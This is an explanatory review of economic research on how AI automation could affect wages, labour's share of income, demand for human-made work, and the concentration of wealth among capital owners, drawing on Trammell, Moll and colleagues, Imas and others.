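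Thompson and colleagues expect algorithms to limit some tasks and compute to limit others. They also doubt that compute will keep growing as Restrepo assumes. Yearly gains in conventional processor performance fell from 52 percent around the turn of the century to 4 percent in 2015–2018, although the graphics chips used for AI kept improving for longer. Better algorithms can partly offset this slowdown. Between 2014 and 2023, they improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have, while more efficient hardware provided a 45-fold gain.

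Cost could also delay automation after it becomes technically possible. Thompson and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis estimating that people would remain cheaper than automation for some computer-vision tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

### Did a falling share raise wages in the past?

Autor and Kausik argue that wages in rich countries would already be higher if labour's share were lower. A technology that gives labour a larger share of output raises wages directly, but if it also produces less, the lost output pushes wages down. They prove that in a competitive economy with constant returns, the labour share that gives the highest wage depends only on the amount of capital per worker. At that share, raising labour's share by 1 percent would reduce output by exactly 1 percent. When labour's share is above that level, further automation lowers the share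 and raises wages.

They estimate the effect for the United States from 1954 to 2019 and for ten European countries and Japan from 1995 to about 2021. In all twelve countries, they estimate that labour's share is above the level that would maximise wages. In the United States, a 1 percent fall in the share (for example, from 60 to 59.4 percent of income) would raise wages by about 2.4 percent. They attribute 15.7 percent of American real wage growth over the period to the falling share, and most of the rest to higher productivity and more capital per hour worked. In the other countries the share rose slightly, which they estimate lowered wages by an amount equal to about 6 percent of the growth that took place.

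They estimate the elasticity of substitution at 0.92 for the United States and 0.72 for the other countries. Since both are below 1, more capital alone would have raised labour's share. Something else must have lowered it in the United States, such as machines taking over new kinds of work.

The 15.7 percent figure is less solid than it looks, because it depends on the units in which capital is measured. The formula behind it uses the logarithm of capital per hour worked. The American result implies an average of very roughly 180 dollars of capital per hour. Measuring the same capital in hundreds of dollars turns 180 into 1.8. With the same elasticity, the formula then implies that a falling share lowers wages, even though the economy hasn't changed. Trammell finds a similar difficulty in Korinek and Suh's calculation: it isn't clear what it means to change labour's share while leaving "the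 technology" otherwise the same. The general point that wages can rise as the share falls does not depend on this estimate.

The estimate also assumes that innovation or investment caused labour's share to fall. Economists still disagree about how much of the American decline came from market power instead. A larger role for market power would mean a smaller true contribution to wages.

### Falling wages with a constant labour share

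Labour's share can also hold steady while many workers lose. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) divides workers into three groups. AI can replace workers in the first group, such as translators and customer-service staff. Workers in the second, such as machine-learning engineers, are needed to build AI. Workers in the third, such as doctors and teachers, use AI but neither build it nor compete with it.

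The model has no capital, and people build the AI, so in a competitive market labour receives 100 percent of income at every stage. Tracking labour's share alone would therefore not reveal any change.

The replaceable workers cannot earn more than the price of the AI that does the same work, and their wages fall as AI gets better. In one of the paper's examples, the three groups are equally large and equally important in production, and AI companies employ both engineers and replaceable workers. According to the model's formulas, by the time AI has taken over all the replaceable work outside the AI industry, output has risen by 10 percent, the engineers' wages by 65 percent and the third group's wages by 10 percent, while the replaceable workers' wages have fallen by 45 percent.

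After that, everyone's wages grow in line with output. But AI would have to become another six times as productive before the replaceable workers' wages returned to their starting level. If these workers cannot help build AI at all, their wages never stop falling.

During the transition, the ratio of engineers' wages to replaceable workers' wages depends only on how productive AI is. Retraining some replaceable workers as engineers therefore helps those who retrain but does not narrow the wage gap between the two groups. If one company has a monopoly over AI, it charges more, which slows adoption. Replaceable workers then lose less, but total output is also lower.

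### When wages fall for workers as a whole

Trammell describes how full automation affects wages when capital becomes very plentiful and nothing else makes human work more productive. In the table, "imperfect substitutes" are machines that can produce everything without people but produce a little more with human help.

| Returns to scale | Imperfect substitutes | Perfect substitutes |
|---|---|---|
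| Decreasing | Either way | Wages fall |
| Constant | Wages rise | Either way |
| Increasing | Wages rise | Wages rise |

Returns to scale decrease when production needs something nobody can make more of, such as land. Trammell argues that a robot able to do a job for a few cents' worth of electricity need not push the wage down to a few cents, though people often suppose it must. If the same electricity can now produce much more, its price will rise. In Trammell's account, wages in general fall only if the growing number of robots leaves each person or robot with less to work with.

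This force looks weak today because natural resources receive only about 5 percent of world income. If that share stayed constant while the combined number of people and robots grew a hundredfold, along with their equipment, wages would fall by about 21 percent, and a 26 percent improvement in technology would offset the loss. Wages would fall much further if resources were hard to replace and their share of income rose.

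Wages can also fall under constant returns, if robots are cheap enough to draw capital away from the equipment that people use. In Trammell's model, if each worker has 200,000 dollars' worth of equipment and capital receives a third of income, firms start building robots once a robot costs less than 400,000 dollars. If the price is 100,000 dollars, they shift capital into robots until each worker, human or robot, has 50,000 dollars' worth of equipment, and wages fall by 37 percent. Further investment does not raise wages again, because firms divide new capital between robots and equipment in proportions that keep equipment per worker at 50,000 dollars. The return on capital rises to about 2.5 times its old level and stays there, whereas Caselli and Manning assume that the interest rate does not change.

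The speed of automation affects wages even when people remain essential for some tasks. Korinek and colleagues note that in standard models the extra return on capital lasts only until investors have built enough new machines, and the long-run gains go to wages. Korinek and Suh describe wages as depending on a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. In one of their scenarios, AI quickly automates much of the work but leaves a long tail of harder tasks. Wages collapse at first, because labour is suddenly abundant, and recover once there is enough capital to make labour scarce again. They also find that slowing automation could bring workers large gains on the way to AGI, but would sacrifice a growing fraction of output.

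Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* combines the arguments about speed and scarcity. In the short run, AI workers could multiply much faster than railways and factories. In the long run, technological progress must slow as it approaches physical limits, and scarce land and energy would then hold wages down. Because AI workers need only electricity, competition with them could push wages below what keeps a person alive. Comparative advantage would not prevent this, because it guarantees that trade is worthwhile but not that wages will buy enough to eat. The essay's guess is that wages have about a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. It stresses that people with dividends, state support or other income could still live well.

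## Whether demand for human work could keep labour's share high

Machines that can do every job might still not replace people in all of them, because some buyers care who does the work. A robot may learn to play a concerto as well as any pianist, but part of the audience will still want to hear a human play. Trammell calls such a performance a human-intrinsic good, which people value partly because a person provides it. His essay with Patel assumed full automation. In his March 2026 essay for Forethought, he asks whether the taste for human work could prevent full automation and keep labour's share high. He finds that this is possible but explains why he doubts it will happen.

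### A mild taste with a large effect

Trammell imagines consumers who buy only two things, machine-made goods (K) and human work (L). Their utility, a number that represents how well their wants are met, is:

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

These people do not care much about human work. They could live comfortably without it, and it can add at most 1 unit of utility, compared with up to 10 from machine goods.

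Consumers adjust their spending until the last dollar spent on each good adds the same utility. Prices are therefore proportional to marginal utility, the utility added by one more unit of a good. This is 10e^(−K) for machine goods and e^(−L) for human work. The table fixes human work at one unit per person because people, unlike machines, cannot multiply on this timescale.

| Machine goods per person | Price of a machine good (human work = 1) | Labour's share |
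|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9% |
| 2 | 3.7 | 12% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 33% |
| 8 | 0.009 | 93% |
| 16 | 0.000003 | 99.995% |

When the quantity of machine goods doubles from 4 units to 8, their price falls by 98 percent, so total spending on them falls sharply. Labour then receives 93 percent of income while providing only about 6 percent of utility. This happens because a good's price depends on the value of its last unit, and people already have nearly all the machine goods they want.

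The result follows whenever the utility from machine goods has a ceiling, so it doesn't depend on the number 10. With a ceiling, their price must eventually fall by more than half each time their quantity doubles. If the price fell by exactly half, the shares would stay constant.

Human work is also a luxury in this example. When there are five units of machine goods and one unit of human work per person, the average consumer spends about half their budget on human work. Someone with less than 38 percent of the average budget buys none, and a very rich person spends about five-sixths of their budget on it.

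### Why standard models miss it

Most growth models treat output as a single good that people can either consume or turn into capital at a fixed rate. Albrecht explicitly adopts this assumption. It means that the price of a machine, measured in consumer goods, never changes, and that human labour can limit consumption only if it also limits the building of machines. Yet hardly anyone cares whether a human built the machines used in production.

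Trammell gives the two activities separate equations:

consumption = u((1 − s)K, L)

yearly growth of K = sAK − δK

Here s is the fraction of machines that build other machines, A is how many each of them can build in a year, and δ is depreciation. Human work appears only in the first equation, so capital can multiply without it, but the things people enjoy still depend partly on it.

The return on capital depends on the good used to measure it. In a 2026 conversation with Patel, Trammell describes a robot that turns into 100 robots within a year. Measured in robots, the return is about 10,000 percent. But if the price of a robot, measured in concert tickets, falls to a hundredth of what it was over that year, a saver who gives up one ticket this year gets one ticket next year, a return of zero.

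Standard models also assume that the rich and the poor divide their budgets in the same way. This lets economists add all goods together into one quantity called consumption, but it rules out luxuries. In *The Race Between Preferences and Technology*, Hubmer (2023) shows that richer American households spend a larger part of their budgets on labour-intensive goods and services, so economic growth by itself pushes labour's share up.

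Unlike most of the studies in the reviews of the elasticity of substitution, Hubmer estimates that capital and labour are gross substitutes, which means that cheaper equipment pushes labour's share down. Until the early 1980s, the taste for labour-intensive goods roughly offset this effect. Then the price of equipment relative to consumer goods began to fall about twice as fast, at around 6 percent a year instead of 3 on the trend lines in an earlier version of the paper (Hubmer 2018). The taste for labour-intensive goods persisted, but it was no longer strong enough to offset the effect of cheaper equipment, and labour's share declined.

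### Very good machines become a small expense

The economist Benjamin Jones makes a related argument based on prices in AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026). (Charles Jones, who writes about weak links, is a different person, though tasks that machines do badly matter to both.) A smartphone multiplies numbers about 5,000 times more cheaply than a person does, minute for minute, so nobody spends much on multiplication. Computers have spread into nearly every workplace and home, yet business investment in computers and software peaks at around 4 percent of GDP.

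Farming followed the same pattern. It once employed 80 to 90 percent of American workers and now employs less than 2 percent. Corn costs about 10 cents a pound at the farm, while a one-pound bag of corn chips costs 4 dollars. Most of the difference pays for transport, packaging, shops and other steps that still need people.

Jones concludes that workers should hope any AI that takes over a task is far better at it than they are. Suppose a meal takes one hour of farming and one hour of cooking, both done by people. A machine then takes over the farming at 98 percent of the cost of a human farmer, and all the farmers become cooks. Now 49 percent of spending on meals goes to machines, and an hour's wage buys only 1 percent more food than before. If the machine instead costs 1 percent as much as a farmer, 1 percent of the spending goes to machines, and an hour's wage buys almost twice as much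 food as it did when people did the farming.

The example assumes that farmers can become cooks and that no machine can cook. Jones accepts that if machines did everything, workers would receive a vanishingly small share of income. He thinks this is far off, partly because people would have to want robots to serve them in virtually everything they care about. His argument therefore also depends on people preferring to be served by humans, which is the only bottleneck that better machines cannot remove.

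Computing has stayed a small expense only because its supply has grown faster than new uses for it. Trammell jokingly restates Moore's law, the long-running fall in the price of computing power, as the value of computation halving every 18 months. AI may have interrupted this trend. Patel points out that renting an H100, an Nvidia chip used for AI, costs more now than it did three years ago, even though better chips have come out since. As models improve, each chip can do more valuable work.

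### How much human work do people want?

In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas (2026) argues that demand for human work could be large. He expects spending to move towards a "relational sector", where the person is part of what the customer is buying. He includes teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare, hospitality and crafts, and counts nearly 50 million American jobs in these fields. He relies on a 2021 study by Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri, who attribute over 75 percent of the historical movement between farming, manufacturing and services to people wanting different things as they got richer, and only about a quarter to changes in relative prices.

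In an experiment by Imas and Kristof Madarasz, people were willing to pay roughly twice as much for the same item once they learned that the experimenters would randomly exclude some others from buying it. The participants were anonymous, so they could not have been showing off. In another experiment, by Imas and Graelin Mandel, people bid on art prints. Being the only copy added 44 percent to the value of a print by a human artist, but 21 percent to one by an AI.

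This is decent evidence that the taste exists, but poor evidence of its size. The premium on a single art print is little help in estimating what fraction of a much larger income people would spend on human work. Many of the 50 million jobs exist because no machine can yet do them, whatever customers would prefer. Imas complains that nobody has measured how much people would pay to keep a human in each kind of job. He claims only that labour's share will remain substantial, not that it will rise or even hold steady.

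Trammell's figures look much less encouraging. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1 percent of American GDP, and wages in that sector less than 0.6 percent. In the conversation with Patel, Imas replied that performers are the wrong comparison. A doctor fills in insurance forms, calls drug companies and talks to patients. If machines took over everything except the talking, and patients would pay more for a human to deliver the diagnosis, the doctor would still have a job. Imas is probably right that 0.6 percent is too narrow a measure, but the 50 million jobs are too broad, and the right figure could be almost anywhere in between.

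### What else could absorb the spending

Labour's share rises towards 1 in Trammell's example because human work is the only thing that stays scarce. In reality, minerals, natural beaches, historical artefacts, flight paths for private jets and patented products might also stay scarce, and the owners of any of them could end up with most of the income. Mining makes up 1.2 percent of American GDP, slightly more than arts, entertainment and recreation. That is too small to show that resource owners will receive most of the income, but human performance starts from a share that is no larger.

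Other goods keep their value because people use them to compete. Trammell calls these contest goods, and his examples include weapons, cybersecurity, lawyers' services and marketing. Their value to each side depends on how much it has relative to its opponents. If everyone's supply doubles, each extra unit improves a side's relative position by half as much as before, so the price halves and the share of income spent on the contest stays the same.

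The share of income spent on a real contest can also fall or rise. Once both sides of a lawsuit have spent enough, the strength of the evidence mostly decides the case, so further spending is useless and the share spent on lawsuits falls. Military spending could instead take a growing share of income. If forces are so large that luck plays no part and the bigger army always wins, an extra unit remains as valuable as ever. A contest that takes a constant share of income would only keep labour's share from reaching 1, but one that takes a growing share could drive labour's share to 0 if machines do the fighting.

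Some people may also always want more of what machines can provide. Trammell's main example is a utilitarian philanthropist who can turn capital into happy artificial minds and values each new one as much as the last. Others might want more years of life, or simply more capital than their rivals. Such people would save more than everyone else, and in the long run their spending could determine the economy's capital share. Patel observes that the richest people already leave most of their wealth in companies, and labour's share depends on all spending, including investment. If people devote 60 percent of their consumption to human work, but half of all income goes into robots built by other robots, labour receives only 30 percent of income.

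### Limited time

Enjoying human work also takes time, and this may be a bigger problem for it than its price. In another of Trammell's formulas, a person spends a fraction L of their time on human-intrinsic goods and the rest on machine-made ones:

u = (1 − L) × N(1 − e^(−K)) + L

An hour with a human is worth 1, and an hour with machine-made entertainment is worth N(1 − e^(−K)), where N is its quality. If N is 2, the machine-made hour is worth more once K passes about 0.7, and then nobody wants human performance, even for free. People already turn down free things for this reason. For example, someone who prefers a driverless taxi would not take a slower ride with a human driver just because it was free.

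The formula partly builds in its conclusion, since the quality of machine entertainment can rise without limit while the value of an hour with a human is fixed at 1. It suits films and taxi rides better than friendship or care, where a person's attention may be most of what the customer wants. But it does show that scarcity alone cannot protect human work, because people must also prefer that work to the best alternative use of the same hour.

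### New goods

Trammell's most persuasive objection concerns goods that nobody has invented yet. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that singers would eventually receive nearly all income, because people would get better at producing horses, cheese and yurts until they had more than enough, while a song would take as much labour as ever. A thousand years later, people still spend almost nothing on singers. They buy newly invented goods such as cars and smartphones, which no number of horses could have replaced.

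In the formula, new inventions raise the ceiling on what machine goods can provide. Trammell writes this as:

u = N(1 − e^(−K/N)) + (1 − e^(−L))

With a ceiling N of 10, 16 units of machine goods per person and one unit of human work, labour's share is about 10 percent. If machine goods multiply tenfold and the ceiling stays at 10, labour's share rises to almost 100 percent. If the ceiling also rises tenfold, labour's share falls to about 1 percent.

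*When GDP Misleads*, by Trammell and Jones (2026), illustrates such a ceiling with the banker Nathan Rothschild, who was enormously rich but died of an infection in 1836 because there was no cure to buy. The paper estimates that new and better goods, among other things, may have raised lifetime utility in the United States more than fivefold since 1940, compared with roughly a doubling under conventional assumptions. That estimate is fragile, since an interest rate 4 percentage points higher would turn the increase into a fall of more than half.

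*Automation, New Technology and Non-Homothetic Preferences* (Struck and Velic, 2019) uses a shift in demand towards more sophisticated goods to explain why labour has kept a substantial share of income despite centuries of automation. But until now people have had to help design and make each new product, whereas under full automation machines could do both.

Imas answers the historical point by saying that craftsmen lost out to factories when most households were too poor to refuse a cheaper shirt or chair. Once such goods cost almost nothing, spending could return to human-made products and personal services. He sees a sign of this in today's rich, who buy handmade clothes and employ personal chefs. In a comment on Imas's essay, Trammell replies that the rich have probably favoured such things since the Dark Ages. Average incomes have grown enormously since then, but ordinary people have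 mostly spent the extra money on new products.

Trammell also gives the example of Coca-Cola, whose original drink has a famous identity and whose maker can limit the supply to whatever earns the most. The drink's share of American soda sales has still fallen from over 50 percent in 1940 to under 20 percent, because other companies kept inventing drinks. Trammell concedes that people might be different. Computers have long played better chess than Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, but people still pay more in total to watch humans play than to watch computers.

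In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, the economists Benzell and Fradkin discuss how far labour's share might fall. Benzell sees a more than 90 percent chance that it drops very far within a century of AGI, to perhaps 5 to 20 percent of income, and less than a 10 percent chance that it falls below 1 percent. His example of work that no machine can do is a Jewish ritual in which the parents of a firstborn son pay five silver coins to a member of the priestly family. Fradkin thinks a virtual priest might be able to perform the ritual, but he also thinks a share below 1 percent is unlikely.

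### Who would earn labour's share

Even a substantial share for labour might not help most workers. Suppose labour receives 30 percent of national income, but a few hundred star singers and athletes earn 29 of those 30 percentage points. All other workers split the remaining 1 percent of national income, just as they would if labour's share had fallen to 1 percent and the stars did not exist. Trammell therefore distinguishes labour's share from typical wages, which could keep shrinking as a fraction of GDP while labour's share stays high.

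How likely demand for human work is to keep labour's share high depends on the kind of work people want. One singer can perform for millions through recordings and broadcasts, so a lot of spending on music can go to very few people. But a nurse or childminder can look after only a few people at a time, so spending on care has to pay many workers.

Past shifts in spending have helped both high-skill and low-skill workers. *The Income Channel to Labor-Market Polarization* finds that the goods and services people buy more of as they get richer rely heavily on high-skill and low-skill occupations. It attributes to this effect 42 percent of the rise in high-skill workers' relative wages in the United States between 1980 and 2016. The figure for low-skill workers is 210 percent, which means that their relative wages would have fallen without the effect.

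## From a high capital share to extreme personal inequality

Suppose the taste for human work turns out to be weak, and capital ends up with nearly all income. How unequal people become then depends on who owns the capital. A group's share of national income is a weighted average of two other shares:

share of income = labour share × share of wages + capital share × share of capital income

As the capital share approaches 1, the first term vanishes. If everyone also earns the same return on what they own, income ends up with the same distribution as wealth.

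Suppose a group earns 20 percent of all wages and owns 3 percent of all wealth. With a capital share of 40 percent, it receives 13.2 percent of national income. With a capital share of 80 percent, it receives 6.4 percent, and with 100 percent, it receives 3 percent. In that last case, the group is worse off than at 40 percent unless AI makes total income at least 4.4 times as large as it would otherwise have been.

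The 3 percent is realistic. The poorer half of American households own less than 3 percent of the country's wealth and the richest tenth own 59 percent, according to a July 2026 speech published by the Bank for International Settlements. Income is less concentrated. In 2024 the highest-earning fifth of households received 52 percent of it and the lowest-earning fifth received 3 percent.

### Houses and shares

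Wealth in the United States is also distributed more unequally than income by Trammell's Gini coefficients, which are 0.75 for wealth and 0.42 for income. The wealth figure is approximate. He first used 0.83, from a report by the bank UBS, and replaced it after the report went offline.

A capital share of 1 would bring the income Gini to 0.75 only if every kind of wealth earned the same return. Trammell expects the assets of the rich to earn more. Real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorest half of Americans, mostly in their own homes, and ordinary houses don't help make chips, robots or energy. He also doesn't expect the value of homeowners' land to make up the difference soon, since the price of a median American house (about 411,000 dollars) buys over 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Most of a house's value comes from the building or from being near other people, and he thinks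 both will matter less. The prediction about being near other people is doubtful if people end up spending heavily on human services, since many of those require the provider to be nearby.

Company shares are the asset most likely to earn more, and few people own many of them. In 2023, American households' holdings of public companies were split as follows:

| Group, ranked by wealth | Share of household-owned public stock |
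|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% |
| Next 9% | 39% |
| Next 40% | 6% |
| Poorest 50% | 1% |

If everyone within each group held the same amount, the Gini coefficient for stock ownership would be 0.90. Replacing each person's holding with their group's average can never raise the coefficient, so this is a lower bound, though Trammell hesitates to call it one. In 2022, 42 percent of Americans owned no stock. Start-ups have fewer owners than public companies, and Trammell expects firms built around AI from the beginning to gain the most. His illustrative figure for the income Gini after full automation is 0.95.

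### How fortunes pull apart

Unequal ownership explains a single jump in income inequality, but the gap keeps widening only if some fortunes grow faster than others. If a family lives entirely off its wealth, that wealth grows each year at its rate of return multiplied by the fraction of the return the family saves.

Suppose two such families start with equal wealth. The first earns 20 percent a year and saves 80 percent of that, so its wealth grows by 16 percent a year. The second earns 15 percent and saves 40 percent of that, so its wealth grows by 6 percent a year. After 50 years, the first family's wealth has multiplied by about 1,670 and the second's by about 18. The second family's share of their combined wealth has fallen from half to about 1 percent.

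The second family lives better for a while. It spends 9 percent of its wealth in the first year, while the first family spends 4 percent, and the first family's spending takes nine years to catch up. The table separates the effects of saving and returns.

| What differs | Growth of wealth | First family's wealth ÷ second's after 50 years | Second family's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving and returns | 16% and 6% | 91 | 1% |
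| Saving only (both earn 20%) | 16% and 8% | 36 | 3% |
| Returns only (both save 80%) | 16% and 12% | 5.8 | 15% |
| Saving and returns, with returns a quarter as high | 4% and 1.5% | 3.4 | 23% |

In these examples, saving matters more than returns. The last row uses returns of 5 and 3.75 percent, which are much closer to what investors are used to. At those returns, the same habits produce a wealth gap of 3.4 to 1, compared with 91 to 1 at high returns. So if full automation raises returns a lot, it can turn an ordinary difference in thrift into a very large difference in wealth.

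The rich have historically saved a larger share of their income than the poor. Piketty attributes this to the rich needing a smaller share for subsistence. Trammell doubts that this is the main reason, because saving rises with income even among people who are far from subsistence, but his argument doesn't depend on the reason. Once nearly all income comes from investments, whoever persistently saves the most will end up among the richest.

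Returns differ partly because good investment management has fixed costs, which are a smaller share of a large fortune. Piketty found that the largest American university endowments earned unusually high returns between 1980 and 2010, and that returns rose with the size of the endowment.

Private markets also concentrate wealth among a few people. Much of each year's economic growth comes from small new firms that expand very fast, often at the expense of established ones. These firms are usually still private, so the gains go to founders, early employees and a few large investors. In the United States, private firms' share of corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent. Trammell links the rise to intangible assets such as proprietary technology, whose value outsiders find hard to judge. Large investors can pay to investigate these assets, but small investors can only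 offer a lower price. Extreme inequality could keep more firms private, because a firm has little reason to go public if the public has almost no money to invest.

The increase from 8 to 19 percent shows that small investors have direct access to less of the market. Compounding depends on how much more private firms earn per dollar, which the increase doesn't measure. Ordinary savers also have some indirect access, because public companies like Microsoft own stakes in private ones like OpenAI and banks lend depositors' money to private firms. AI might narrow the gap further by making intangible assets easier to value, though Trammell expects some gap to remain.

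Today, new firms also break up old fortunes. A founder who starts with little and becomes a billionaire gains wealth that would otherwise have gone to the biggest investors of the previous generation. Trammell argues that this will end when the entrepreneurs are AI systems, which investors own and can pass on to their heirs.

### Heirs and gamblers

Today a child from a poor family can earn a good wage and save from it. Under full automation, a child's wealth would depend on how much the parents have per child and how much of it they pass on. A generation that spends the family fortune would leave its descendants no way to rebuild it. The timing of gifts would also matter, because wealth that grows by 16 percent a year multiplies by 86 in 30 years. Someone who inherits at 60 may have spent most of their life with a tiny fraction of what they eventually receive.

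At such growth rates, having many children would hardly dilute a family's fortune. Each of four children would inherit a quarter of the wealth, but that wealth would have grown 86-fold over the generation. Charitable foundations would also keep growing despite the rules meant to limit them. American law generally requires them to spend at least 5 percent of their assets each year, but a foundation that earned 20 percent and spent 5 would double in size every five years.

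The remaining source of divergence is risk. Trammell cites the Kelly rule, a formula for the bet size that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. For example, suppose a yearly gamble returns either three dollars for every dollar staked or nothing, with equal odds. On average it pays a profit of 50 percent, but someone who stakes everything each year has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of having any money left after ten years. Someone who stakes 5 percent of their wealth each year will typically be 9 times richer after a century. The Kelly rule prescribes a stake of 25 percent, which typically makes the investor about 360 times richer over the same period. With a stake of 50 percent, the typical investor ends the century no richer than they began.

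If everyone saves at the same rate and can make the same investments, people who invest in roughly this way will almost certainly own nearly everything in the very long run. This is a mathematical limit, and it may take centuries to matter. Trammell advises people who start far behind to take even more risk. They will probably lose everything, but he sees no other way for them to catch up.

### Automation and the return on wealth

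Extreme inequality can arise even when people are equally thrifty and equally skilled at investing. In *Uneven Growth*, Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022) build a model in which all households have the same preferences and earn the same return, and luck makes their wealth differ. Each year a household has a 4.5 percent chance of a "dissipation shock", which wipes out its wealth and leaves it with only its wages. The shock represents spendthrift heirs, failed businesses and other ways of losing a fortune.

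The link from the capital share to inequality takes three steps:

1. Treat wages as the interest on an imaginary asset, and add that asset to each household's actual wealth. A household that avoids a shock sees this combined wealth grow at some rate g.
2. If p is the yearly rate of shocks, a fraction e^(−pt) of households go t years without one, and their combined wealth multiplies by e^(gt). The fraction of households with more than X times the starting amount is therefore X^(−p/g). This is a Pareto distribution, and the ratio g/p measures how unequal its top end is.
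3. For total capital to stay constant, new saving must replace what the shocks destroy. Saving equals g × (capital + the imaginary asset), and losses equal p × capital. So g/p equals capital divided by combined wealth, which is also capital's share of income after depreciation.

Inequality at the top therefore equals the net capital share. For people who earn the same wage, the formula implies:

| Net capital share | Income share of the top 1% |
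|---|---|
| 20% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 80% | 40% |
| 90% | 63% |
| 95% | 79% |

Everyone in this table is equally talented and patient, and the people at the top are those who have gone longest without a disaster. The distribution is stable at any capital share below 1, so the model supports the claim that a high capital share produces extreme inequality, but not that inequality must rise forever.

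The same model explains why automation raises returns. When fortunes keep disappearing, households have to be paid more to keep rebuilding the stock of capital. In equilibrium the return on wealth is:

return = discount rate + p × θ × net capital share

Here the discount rate measures impatience, and θ measures how strongly households prefer steady spending. Automation raises the capital share, so it permanently raises the return. Caselli and Manning reached a more hopeful result about wages, but they assumed that the interest rate would not change. In an example by Moll and colleagues, automation raises capital's gross share from 34.5 to 43 percent, as happened in the United States between 1980 and 2014. The return on wealth rises from 6.5 to 7.2 percent and output rises by 11 percent, but average wages are 3 percent lower by 2020 and still 1 percent lower in the long run.

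Interest rates on government bonds have fallen since 1980, which poses a difficulty for this account. Moll and colleagues reply that the relevant measure is the overall return on investors' wealth, including shares, private businesses and the effect of borrowing to invest. They estimate that this return has risen by 0.5 to 2 percentage points, and that the gap between it and the level set by impatience and economic growth has risen by 1.5 to 3.5 points. This gap is a more general version of Piketty's comparison of returns with growth. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* uses the same mechanism to generate concentrated wealth.

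The simple model produces much less inequality than exists today. The net capital share is about 0.2, while the measured index of top income inequality is about 0.7. Moll and colleagues close the gap by adding risky investments. In that version, automating routine jobs raises the index from 0.54 to 0.65, about three quarters of the increase that Piketty, Saez and Zucman estimated. If the Pareto formula described the whole population, the top 1 percent's income share would rise from 12 to 20 percent.

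Moll and colleagues find that shifting income from wages to capital has had a small direct effect on inequality, compared with the change in who owns the capital. That is plausible for a rise in the capital share from 34.5 to 43 percent. It would not hold for a rise to nearly 100 percent, which by Trammell's figures would add at least 0.33 to the income Gini before any compounding starts.

### Wage inequality may fall first

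AI could make wages more equal and wealth less equal at the same time. *AI Adoption and Inequality*, an IMF working paper (Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli, 2025), adapts the model to Britain with survey data on 28,588 employees. Earlier automation mostly threatened routine, lower-paid work. With AI, about 60 percent of workers near the 90th percentile of income have jobs in which it can do a large part of the tasks, compared with 15 percent near the 10th percentile. But high earners also have the most wealth, and they keep more of it in shares and other risky assets.

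The main AI scenario assumes that capital's share rises by 5.5 percentage points between 2014 and 2048, as much as it did under earlier automation between 1980 and 2014. The table gives changes in the Gini coefficients on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Scenario | Wage Gini | Wealth Gini | Output | Average wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier automation | +2.05 | +6.89 | +9.6% | +0.2% |
| AI replaces workers in some tasks | −1.73 | +7.18 | +10.6% | +0.2% |
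| AI also makes some workers more valuable | −0.22 | +7.16 | +10.6% | +0.2% |
| Firms choose how much AI to adopt | −3.91 | +13.67 | +20.7% | −0.5% |

Wage inequality falls in the main scenario because high earners lose work to AI while low earners benefit from higher productivity. The highest earners still gain overall, since their extra capital income exceeds the wages they lose. In the last row, firms adopt far more AI because replacing a high-paid worker saves more than replacing a low-paid one, and capital's share rises by 10.2 points.

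The fall in wage inequality is the more fragile result. It nearly disappears if AI makes well-paid workers more productive, and it may also be temporary. Benzell and Myers (2026), in *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, find that inequality among workers often falls at first as automation improves and then rises.

Wealth inequality rises in every scenario, partly because the model assumes that only one household in ten can invest in capital, while the rest hold bonds. Rockall and colleagues chose that proportion to fit existing wealth data, so the forecast assumes that today's unequal access to capital will persist. The model also assumes that nobody changes occupation or becomes unemployed, and that no new kinds of job appear.

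### Who captures AI's profits

The people who develop a new technology often keep little of its value. Railway companies and their engineers received only a small part of the growth that railways made possible. Trammell acknowledges in a note that most of it went to people who bought and sold the goods that trains carried more cheaply. AI's users may also gain more than its owners.

Analysts disagree about how much AI companies will earn. In an E-Commerce Times article, the technology analyst Rob Enderle says that wealth will probably concentrate among a few very large cloud companies, because AI needs huge amounts of capital, specialised chips and data. Robert Atkinson, president of the Information Technology & Innovation Foundation, a think tank, called the idea of massive profits from an AI oligopoly "far-fetched".

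Even if Atkinson is right, the argument for extreme inequality still holds, because it concerns owners of capital in general. If competition eliminates the AI companies' profits, the gains go to their customers through lower prices and to the owners of whatever AI makes more valuable. What railways made more valuable included labour, which every business needed. Under full automation, it would instead be chips, power stations, land and other firms, all of which also have owners. Lower prices would still make everyone better off in absolute terms, possibly by a great deal, so the railway example is a better argument against predictions of mass poverty than against predictions of unequal shares.

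### Pooling, spending and losing capital

Index funds and pension funds let small savers own shares in thousands of companies. If small savers could also invest in private firms at low cost, the difference in returns between rich and poor might mostly disappear. Even then, unequal saving alone would leave one family in the two-family example 36 times richer than the other. Funds also don't help the quarter of Americans who have nothing to invest.

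The type of fund also matters. Rockall and colleagues treat British pensions that promise a fixed income as safe assets, like government bonds, because their members gain nothing directly when companies become more profitable. The fund's choice of companies matters too. In his conversation with Trammell and Imas, Patel asks what would happen to a scheme that gave everyone shares if Anthropic became worthless and an unknown robotics company took over its business.

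Fortunes also get spent or lost, but this limits inequality less than one might expect. Suppose 100 families have wealth that grows by 16 percent a year, and each has a 4.5 percent chance every year of losing everything. After 50 years, about 10 families still have their fortunes, each roughly 1,670 times its original size, and the other 90 have nothing unless they have found a way to start again. In the simple model of Moll and colleagues, more frequent losses do not reduce inequality at the top, because they make capital scarcer, which raises the return and lets the surviving fortunes grow faster.

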